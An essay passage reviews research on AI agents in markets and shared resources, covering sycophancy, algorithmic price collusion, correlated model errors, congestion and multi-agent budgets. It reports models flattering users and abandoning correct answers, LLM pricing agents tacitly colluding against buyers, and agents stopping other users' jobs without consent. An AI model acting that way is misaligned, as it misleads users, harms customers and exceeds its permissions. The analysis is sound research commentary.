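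Akerlof's buyers know they can't tell good cars from bad. A user of AI may be confident in her judgment and still prefer the worse model because it is more pleasant. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test on medical and mathematical questions, in which models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7%, they dropped a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed.

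Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both how accurate such models are and how much people like them. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions: one told to put accuracy above agreement, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and a default with no special instructions. They tested each version on questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

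About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, half to discuss political questions and half to improve an email they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. But they didn't rate the flattering versions above the default. A provider that already flatters as much as the default seems to have little to gain from flattering more, but it would lose approval if it stopped. The emails were equally good with all four versions, so flattery did no harm in this task that people could have noticed.

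Those participants never compared models, but the 500 people in an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did. They talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Their most distinctive reasons were that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many of them therefore knew what they were choosing, and economists who accept consumer sovereignty would see nothing wrong with that. The choice is harder to defend if the flattery also misleads people about how good the advice is. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people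 trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more, even though it could harm their judgment.

Competition pushes providers to improve whatever users judge models by. If users judge by how the conversation felt, every provider has a reason to flatter, so rivals share this bias. Being able to tailor a model to each user, which helps in Collina and colleagues' follow-up, also helps a provider learn what each user likes to hear. Users are better off when they soon find out whether the advice was right. The bakery owner can compare forecasts with sales, and a company can test a model on tasks whose answers it already knows, but someone who asks whether to leave a marriage has no similar way to check the advice.

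### When AI sets the prices

Competition can also fail on price. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, typically because each expects the others to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to do this by trial and error. Each program set one firm's price in a simulated market and learned only from its results. Without being told to collude, the programs learned to respond to price cuts by lowering their own prices, then return to the high price. Critics replied that such programs need very long training, that competitors could easily exploit them, and that prices might have stayed high because the programs experimented too little.

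Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of them in the same kind of market, told them to maximize long-run profit, and gave them no way to communicate. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and some apparently harmless changes to the wording of the instructions raised them further. When the researchers replaced an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. The paper's 2026 revision reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

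These pairs mostly ran on the same model, while real competitors may use different ones. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) therefore simulated markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with reasoning at its lowest setting. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Sellers had a strong incentive to undercut, because one that dropped its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit.

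| Models setting the four prices | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers had a low index, but buyers did not benefit, because prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost customers. Mixing models did not reliably lower the index, and the market pairing Gemini with Claude was the most collusive. The market with one seller using each model was nearly competitive. Its difference from the average single-model market looks significant on its own (p = 0.017), but not after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.117).

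*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case that differences between sellers break up collusion. Two patient agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1 held prices 22% above the competitive level. This gap fell to 10% when one of the two pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. With three sellers the gap was 36%, but it was only 11% with four and 3% with five. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

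How a seller sets up its agent may matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which two sellers offer identical goods, so all buyers go to the cheaper one and theory predicts prices near cost. When the agents set a new price every period and had the full record of both sellers' prices, buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. When the agents had only a summary of their own results and revised their prices every 25 or 50 periods, buyers kept 95%. High prices could also be undercut. One conventional learning program stayed just below a language model's price and took 71% of the profit, and after about 200 periods the language model abandoned its high price and both prices fell.

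All these markets are artificial, with fixed demand and no new competitors. The best field evidence concerns older software. German petrol stations' margins rose when both stations in a local two-station market adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one did. This fits the experiments fairly well, and together they give more reason to worry about two or three sellers with similar agents than about a market with many different ones. Buyers can use AI agents too, but *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

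### People outside the conversation

An agent that holds the price at 2.05 makes money for the seller who uses it, at his customers' expense. It is well aligned in Collina and colleagues' terms, because their condition considers only the user's utility. Their follow-up has many users, but each user's utility depends only on her own action and the state of the world. One user therefore can't harm another in either model, and neither model includes anyone other than users and providers.

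The theorems therefore apply equally to a user who wants to hurt somebody. If a landlord wants letters that will frighten tenants out of their homes, a model perfectly aligned with him would write them. When the condition holds, competition gives him a result nearly as good, even if some providers would rather refuse him.

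## Independent judgment and correlated mistakes

The fourth premise of the case for AI is that people notice their mistakes and don't all make the same ones. Mistakes are independent when knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict anyone else's. Independent mistakes mostly cancel in an average or a total, such as a region's order for flour. Bakers who all copy one model's forecast share its errors, so their mistakes aren't independent.

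Most cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose $N$ people make errors that average zero in the long run. Each person's error has variance $\sigma^2$ (its average square), and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they move in lockstep. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply this formula to groups of AI agents:

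$$\text{variance of the average error} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The square of the sum of the $N$ errors contains $N$ squared errors, which average $\sigma^2$ each, and $N(N-1)$ products of two different people's errors, which average $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing the total by $N^2$ gives the formula.

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $N = 100$, the variance is 0.01 if $\rho = 0$, but 0.307 if $\rho = 0.3$. In the second case, adding more people barely helps, because only the first term shrinks as the crowd grows. With a million people the variance is still 0.3, so the crowd is about as accurate as three independent people.

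### How similar models' mistakes are

Different AI models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. If the three are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would remove only about 15% of the error variance. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, and at 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would remove more than half. For both models and people, some of the correlation probably comes from the events themselves, since an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

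Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem of correlated mistakes. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%, including most of the questions the vote got wrong.

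Ross and colleagues looked for the same pattern in trading. They split each trade into the part that responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and the remainder. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, an agent should buy, but the recent price trend or an analyst's opinion may also affect its order. They gave seven models 64 scenarios and measured how strongly the remainders correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was stronger in pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability. The floor $\rho\sigma^2$ was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021, so averaging any number of such models could remove at most about half of that variance.

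Two models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than two from different providers, and Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers would not address the main cause. The evidence for this is weak because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, but it found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer. This larger comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that using more providers helps somewhat. The leftover part of a trade also isn't always a mistake. If two capable models react sensibly to the same analyst's report, Ross and colleagues' method counts that as correlation too.

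### When every trader reads the same news

Correlation can be useful when the shared judgment is right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders placed random orders, and the rest were AI agents that all ran on the same model in any one simulation and saw a slightly unreliable estimate of the true value. With all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced the random traders. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between price and value ranged from 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly because Gemini traded more aggressively when the two differed.

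The researchers then told every AI agent, in eight pieces of commentary per round, that the estimate was 25–30% too high and that they should trade on a lower one. A larger share of AI agents now made the price less accurate. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap was five to seven times what it was with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was vague and mixed. The random traders did better because they didn't read the commentary and their errors canceled out.

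These results come from a very simple market with one asset and no human professionals who might have profited by betting against the commentary. Random traders are also a low standard of comparison. The false commentary was unanimous and included an instruction, so the experiment shows what happens when a falsehood reaches every agent, but not how often that would happen. Some evidence comes from real markets. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) reports that Meng and Chen modeled how correlated AI signals add to market-wide risk. In their model, this risk grows faster than the share of AI users. They validated the model on the holdings that large US investors report to the regulator.

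Measuring correlation in quiet periods may also understate the danger. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that trading agents can make different forecasts in calm times and still pick out the same features of the market, which reduces how much they can disagree under stress.

### A better algorithm with worse results

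Users may choose the same model even when doing so is harmful. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show why in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They go in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

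Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Suppose also that a ranking becomes steadily less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
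|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it they get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 they would each get if both used their own evaluators. This is because the firm that hires second has to take the runner-up from a shared ranking that may have put the wrong candidate first. If it used its own evaluators, it would have a good chance of finding the best candidate when the first firm had overlooked her.

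Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how errors are distributed, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that two competing firms will both choose to use, even though together they would do better with independent human evaluators. The losses in their examples are small, at about 4% in one with two firms and 0.551 instead of 0.552 per firm in one with three. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms gain from using it. With some error distributions, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and with others a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

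Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses its own source of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would give. This holds for any number of firms and sources. They find this reassuring, though losing up to half the value is a lot. The guarantee assumes that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. It weakens if sources are systematically biased, and with enough bias the loss has no limit. That is a serious exception for AI, because the evidence on AI models' errors would lead one to expect many models to share a bias.

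### The defense of shared algorithms

Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms against many of their critics in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The paper first addresses the objection that the same people may be rejected everywhere, which *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls "outcome homogenization". Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. With separate algorithms, someone whom every firm ranks second can be among the ten, because each firm may hire a different favorite.

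This reply works for jobs because their number is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it doesn't work for film awards, since every jury can choose the same actor. Many uses of AI are more like the awards. If a model fails to recognize a rare disease, every clinic that relies on it may send the same patient home. Clinics don't have a fixed number of diagnoses to make, so none of them has to reconsider the patient.

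They also consider whether a shared algorithm makes the system too easy to game, since everyone has a single target. They find it depends on the case. A candidate facing many algorithms might still game one firm's algorithm instead of getting better at the work.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop people from experimenting. Suppose a good new treatment happens to fail its first few patients. If every clinic consults the same records and chooses whatever looks best so far, nobody tries it again. If ten groups of clinics keep separate records, the treatment will probably have better luck in one of them, and that group will keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better of two options. This supports the case Hayek's followers make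 for scattered experiments, but only if the experimenters don't all get their ideas from the same place.

Hedden and Raghavan's main answer is that a shared algorithm can combine many separate ones. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they averaged all the firms' independent estimates into one shared ranking. Firms chose better people with this ranking than with their own separate estimates, and both methods did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. But somebody has to make the independent estimates first, and firms have less reason to pay for their own once a good shared ranking is available. Hedden and Raghavan admit that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. And when the opinions are not independent, combining them may achieve little, as in the vote on Colombian law.

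People's judgments are not independent either. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so replacing them with a few models exchanges one set of shared biases for another. Central control could easily make this problem worse. An office that tested every model and approved only the most accurate one would improve the average decision while removing whatever variety the other models provided.

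### Agents that need to differ

People sometimes know they would do better by choosing differently from everyone else. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can choose differently in such cases. They gave 301 people and 16 models open-ended prompts, such as "name any city in the world." One group only had to answer, another was rewarded for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

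| Reward | Two people | Two copies of one model | Average over all pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models understood the task, since their written reasoning was mostly about choosing something obscure when they were rewarded for differing. But two copies that reason alike can settle on the same obscure city. Setting the models to produce more random text helped, though people still did better. A simpler remedy was to have each model list 100 possible answers and pick one at random, which reduced agreement between copies to 12% and between different models to 3%. So the models can differ when someone tells them how, but they don't do it well on their own. The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may have learned to differ without being told how.

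These partners had one chance and could not react to each other. In a market, crowding has consequences that lead people to make different choices. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 AI agents that each hired one of 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each company had limited daily capacity and raised its price when it had to turn loads away. On the first day, the most popular company was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run. Agents running on GPT, Claude and Gemini all had the same favorite.

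The favorite's lead didn't last. In one run, its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum. Agents that it turned away tried other companies, including new ones with no customer ratings. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favorite's share fell more slowly but ended up much the same, so limits on capacity caused most of the decline. The correction was incomplete, since the three most popular companies still had 42% of recent first choices at the end, compared with 18% if agents had chosen at random. It was also expensive for the shippers, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and their gains from trade halved.

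Dividing the shippers among the three providers' models made no clear difference, but only five runs used mixed models, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Showing each company's remaining capacity for the day reduced concentration by about a third and doubled the shippers' gains, because agents could see which companies were filling up before choosing one. All 50 agents had nearly the same instructions, so real shippers would probably agree less on the first day.

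This market avoided failure because customers had to go elsewhere once a truck was full. Drivers choosing between two free roads have no price to spread them out, but they can see the traffic. A false belief has no limit on how many people can adopt it. If one clinic takes a wrong dosage from a model, the next clinic can get the same dosage just as easily, without a higher price or a longer queue as a warning.

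### A billion users and a few models

A billion people can make their own decisions, with nobody giving them orders, and still make nearly the same mistakes. The market comparison needs independence in the statistical sense. Suppose that users divide equally among $M$ models, and that the correlation between two users' errors is $\rho_s$ if they use the same model and $\rho_d$ if they use different ones. For a very large number of users, the variance of their average error is then

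$$\sigma^2\left(\rho_d + \frac{\rho_s - \rho_d}{M}\right).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\rho_s = 0.5$, $\rho_d = 0.3$ and four models, this is 0.35, so the billion users are about as accurate together as three independent people. Doubling the number of models lowers the figure only to 0.325. The number of providers matters for other reasons too, but adding more can't remove the part of the error that comes from similar training data or from reading the same false report.

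The crowd may still be more accurate than it was without AI. If the models cut each user's error variance from 1 to 0.5, the variance of the average error is 0.175. Without AI, with a correlation of 0.2 between people's errors, it would be slightly higher, at 0.2. A shared model that is accurate enough therefore improves the estimate of a quantity like the region's total flour order, even though it makes users' errors more correlated.

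Correlated mistakes can make the worst day much worse without changing the average. Suppose that each of 1,000 clinics has a 1% chance of sending out a wrong dosage on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten clinics get it wrong each day and hardly ever more than 25, so the hospitals can cope. If all the mistakes come from one shared flaw, no clinic gets it wrong on about 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 get it wrong on the remaining day. The average is ten a day in both cases. The shared mistake is also harder to notice, because a clinic that checks with its neighbors finds that they all agree.

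Users can restore some independence by adding what they know. The bakery owner who corrects the model's forecast because of a street fair, or compares it with her own sales book, brings in information that other bakers lack. But if the model is usually better than she is, overruling it will cost her money on most days. The main benefit of her independence is that the region doesn't run out of bread when the model is wrong, and that benefit goes largely to other people.

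## Agents that share a resource without a price

People who use AI often share a limited resource with other users, such as a road, a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. Each user's choice changes what is left for the others. In a market, the price would rise as the resource ran short. Most experiments with groups of AI agents have no such price, so they test decentralized use of AI more directly than they test markets.

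### Congestion and the commons

In a congestion game, an option gets worse for everyone using it as more people choose it. Suppose 1,000 people could drive into town, and the trip is worth between $0 and $10 to each of them, with values spread evenly. Every car costs each driver one cent in delay. People drive as long as the trip is worth more to them than the delay, so 500 of them do, and each loses $5 to traffic. The trip is worth $7.50 to these drivers on average, so they gain an average of $2.50 each, or $1,250 in total. If only the 333 people who value the trip most had driven, the delay would have cost them $3.33 each, and the total gain would have been about $1,670.

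Each driver in this example makes a sensible choice for themselves. Someone who values the trip at $5.50 gains 50 cents by driving, but delays every other driver by an extra cent, which costs the others about $5 in total. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026), which has a version of this example, attributes the loss to drivers ignoring the congestion they cause. A toll of $3.33 would remove the loss, because only people who value the trip above $6.67 would then drive. The toll equals the total cost of the delay that one more driver would cause the other 333.

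A commons is a resource that many people can draw on and that overuse can destroy. AI researchers often study it with GovSim, a simulated fishery. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a simplified version in which a lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each agent takes what it wants, whatever is left doubles (up to 100), and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. If five agents take 10 units each from a full lake, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so each can catch 120 over 12 rounds. If each takes 20 in the first round, the lake is empty. An agent that takes one extra unit keeps all of it. The next round's stock is then two units smaller, but if the five share that loss equally, the agent loses only 0.4. If all five take extra for this reason, they all end up with less than if none had.

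Most groups of AI agents in the original GovSim study (2024) failed to preserve their shared resource, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a later version, in which five agents write rules for a fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can penalize excessive catches. In one setting, with too few fish for all five, the agents readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing members but almost never passed them, which isn't obviously a failure on their part.

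### Two roads and one warning

The researchers who simulated the market for trucks also studied a very simple congestion game. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, $N$ commuters choose between two identical roads every day. If $n$ of them take a road, the trip takes

$$20 + 80\,\frac{n}{N}\ \text{minutes}.$$

At an even split, everyone travels for 60 minutes and nobody can save time by switching. People who act in their own interest therefore also serve the common good, unlike the drivers going into town.

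Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4-mini chose between two roads each day for 60 days, each knowing the rules and its own last five trips. Without any public report, nearly all of them changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth and the average trip took 96 minutes. When they saw the previous day's times for both roads, the average fell to 71 minutes. With a tip that only named the less crowded road, it was 64 minutes, not far from the 60.8 that coin flips would give. The average rose to 95 minutes when the tip included one more sentence, warning that many drivers would see it and switch, so the recommended road might become congested.

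About 96% of the agents now used the same road and stayed there. At a split of 47 to 3, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road, and its trip would take $20 + 80 \times 4/50 = 26.4$ minutes. Nearly every agent passed up this saving of about 69 minutes day after day, and none of the ten groups left this pattern in 100 days. In their reasons, the agents mostly mentioned other drivers switching, and they avoided the nearly empty road because they expected everyone else to take it.

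This happened because the agents' judgments were correlated. One model gave the same wrong forecast to everybody who used it. A missing toll wasn't the cause, because at an even split the right toll would be the same on both roads, and at 47 to 3 it would only add to a large incentive that the agents were already ignoring. Giving the agents different information helped. When only 5 of 20 agents got the tip with its warning and the rest got the previous day's times, the average was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody was warned and 95 when everybody was.

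Not every model locked in. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning pushed agents the same way but added only about 3 and 5 minutes respectively, and neither model settled permanently on one road. The original GPT model also didn't lock in when the researchers turned on its reasoning, and it averaged 70 to 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked in at around 90 minutes with or without the warning, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the mistake.

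People did much better. Twelve groups of 20 played the game, half with the previous day's times and half with the tip and warning. Both halves averaged about 62 minutes. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it. This variety may have kept the roads balanced, though the experiment didn't test its effect separately. Ezaki and colleagues then put people and GPT agents on the same roads and gave all of them the tip and warning.

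| Agents among 20 commuters | Average trip, everyone | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 min | 62 min | – |
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 62 min | 57 min | 67 min |
| 15 | 71 min | 44 min | 80 min |
| 20 | 96 min | – | 96 min |

The people learned to take whichever road the agents avoided. This is a kind of decentralized correction, and it worked well until the agents outnumbered the people. Five people can't balance the traffic when 15 agents choose the same road. The overall average also hides who was delayed most. If the agents had been driving for clients, those clients would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as people who chose for themselves. In a market, the clients would probably notice and change agents, but the game didn't allow that.

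### A server that nobody uses

Crowding can also waste capacity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each have one job to run on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A has recovered from a failure and can now handle six jobs per round, while Server B can handle two. The public status report still lists A as down.

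The agents first had to discover that A was working. In a controlled test, two models that were not told A could recover never tried it in 1,152 decisions. When they received a 69-word explanation and the report marked its figures as delayed, one model chose A 58% of the time and the other 99%. With the explanation but a shorter report that lacked this label, they hardly ever chose A.

The next problem was that too many agents acted on the same good news. Nine jobs were left for the final round, and the researchers showed all nine agents a record of a successful request at A. A could take six jobs and B two, so eight could have finished. Four of the five models sent practically every request to A, so about six jobs finished while B sat idle. A accepted requests by lottery, which gave each agent a 6 in 9 chance, but any one of them could have had a certain place by switching to B. The fifth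 model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B and finished 4.9 jobs on average.

If nine agents each chose A independently with a probability of about 74%, they would finish 7.4 jobs on average. None of the five models did that well when given only the success record. Telling two of them how many competitors they had didn't reliably help, but a random number helped two models. When each agent in a group received a different number, with no instruction about what to do with it, GPT-6.1 Sol went from 6.0 finished jobs to 7.25 and Gemini from 5.0 to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, Sol finished only 5.1 and Gemini 5.5. The different numbers had no meaning, but they gave otherwise identical agents a basis for choosing differently. They had almost no effect on two other models.

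Crowding caused no waste when only six jobs were left or when the agents had one more round to try again, so the waste depended on high demand and a short deadline.

### Scarcity and abundance

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) mainly studies the effect of scarcity. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them and overloaded if too many tried. When it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, simple agents that in effect flipped a weighted coin caused the fewest overloads. When it could serve more, a varied population of agents that learned from experience brought overloads close to zero.

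Group sizes mostly explain this result. The agents tended to split into two blocs of three and one agent on its own. A bloc of three that acts together fits within a capacity of four but overloads a capacity of two.

The evidence about intelligence is weaker. The models are GPT-2 and others of similar size, tiny by current standards. They only predict the next number in a series, and Johnson's code turns that prediction into a decision and sets the rules by which agents form factions. The coin flippers also had an advantage. Johnson set their probability of using the resource to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so their demand matched the supply on average. He also reports that some individuals benefit from the chaos. With room for one agent, the system overloaded 91.5% of the time, while the most successful group won 84.2% of its rounds. But an agent also scored a point for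 staying away from an overloaded resource, so about nine in ten of those wins must have come from not using it.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports that larger models often did worse than coin flips in a similar game, and that more capable models failed more. It used models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now out of date. In Johnson's game, every successful use is worth one point, whoever gets it. The game can therefore measure overloads, but not whether the resource went to those who needed it most, which is the main thing a price is supposed to achieve.

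### One agent for everyone, or one each

People who share a budget or a calendar can hand their decisions to one planner, which drivers on a public road can't easily do. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves all users at once, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The teams were tested with and without the ability to send messages. The comparison covers 77 scenarios in four environments and uses five recent models, though not every model ran in every environment.

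In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers ask agents to run jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the small units of text that providers use to measure model usage. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens but the budget is 100 million. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, the team that could exchange messages scored 30%, and the team that couldn't scored 7%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32%, 12% and 2%.

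Teams spent tokens on jobs that never finished, and in larger teams many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because it freed tokens for more valuable work. A market would also move the tokens, but the users who gave them up would be paid.

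Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. When they told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Each user still had a separate agent, so the teams seem mainly to have lacked someone to set priorities. Priorities also mattered in the second environment, where four programmers' agents had to get code tested and merged before a deadline. The Opus 5 team achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. When the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, the team reached about 97%, even without a leader.

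The third environment is a fully booked clinic. To see an urgent patient, an agent has to move a routine appointment and then rebook the person it moved. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams did both in 70.2% of cases and the coordinator in 84.6%. The agents often had the facts but avoided moving anyone's appointment. Opus 5 tended to offer a later day, while Sonnet 5 suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), relying on shared patient notes instead.

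Three instructions changed this: to accept only a same-day visit for an urgent patient, to act on information even if it came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. The instructions helped more than replacing each team with a single coordinator, which reached 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators apparently worked without these instructions, so they might have improved too.

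In the last environment, personal assistants place a group food order or book a trip, and one user has a special request. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did. Somebody had nearly always sent it to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent paid before receiving it. When a check blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the runs that Opus 5 teams had failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the check.

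The coordinator has some advantages in these comparisons. It sees everyone's requests, and the token budget test is scored on a total that no user's agent was told to maximize. Maximizing that total may require giving one researcher nothing, which is not a Pareto improvement. So part of the gap could reflect the agents' loyalty to their own users. But nobody benefits when agents spend tokens on jobs they don't finish or place an order without reading a message. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that agents can each be well aligned and still need rules for the group, and the clinic is a good example.

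A coordinator can also be worse than competition. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes an experiment in which a leading model assigned tasks to other models. This cost four times as much as letting the models compete for the tasks, and the results were worse. But the models all worked for the same person, so the experiment involved no conflict between users.

### What a price might change

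Nobody pays for the scarce resource in any of the experiments with roads, servers, seven agents or shared budgets. A driver loses time in traffic, but he isn't charged for the delay he causes others. The personal assistants spend money on meals and rooms, but the space left in the group's shared order has no price. So the experiments show that agents acting separately can waste a shared resource, but not whether agents in a working market would do the same.

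Today's software also leaves open the question of who gets a resource when many agents want it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists standard protocols that let an agent reach a service, pay for it and prove its identity, but its entry for this question is "Not yet answered".

The token budget looks like the best candidate for a price. One option is to use tradable credits, which economists have proposed for roads. *Assessing the impacts of tradable credit schemes through agent-based simulation* (2025) explains that a regulator gives travelers an initial allowance and lets them trade, which fixes total use without taking money from road users as a group. Each researcher could start with an equal share of the tokens and sell what she didn't need. Her agent would then have a reason to drop a minor job. This wouldn't help with agents that never act or don't read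 their messages.

A price also has to respond to demand. Electric cars that charge whenever power is cheap can all start at once and create a new peak. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) cites a national study in which the peak from car charging was 75% higher with fixed price forecasts than with prices that reacted to the charging. Like the tip about the empty road, a price that doesn't react gives everyone the same reason to use the same resource at the same time.

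Somebody has to set such a price, but that person may not need to know much. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) notes that tolls based only on information about one road can give guarantees similar to those of tolls based on the whole network. The toll-setter has to measure how traffic slows a road, but doesn't have to ask anyone why they are driving.

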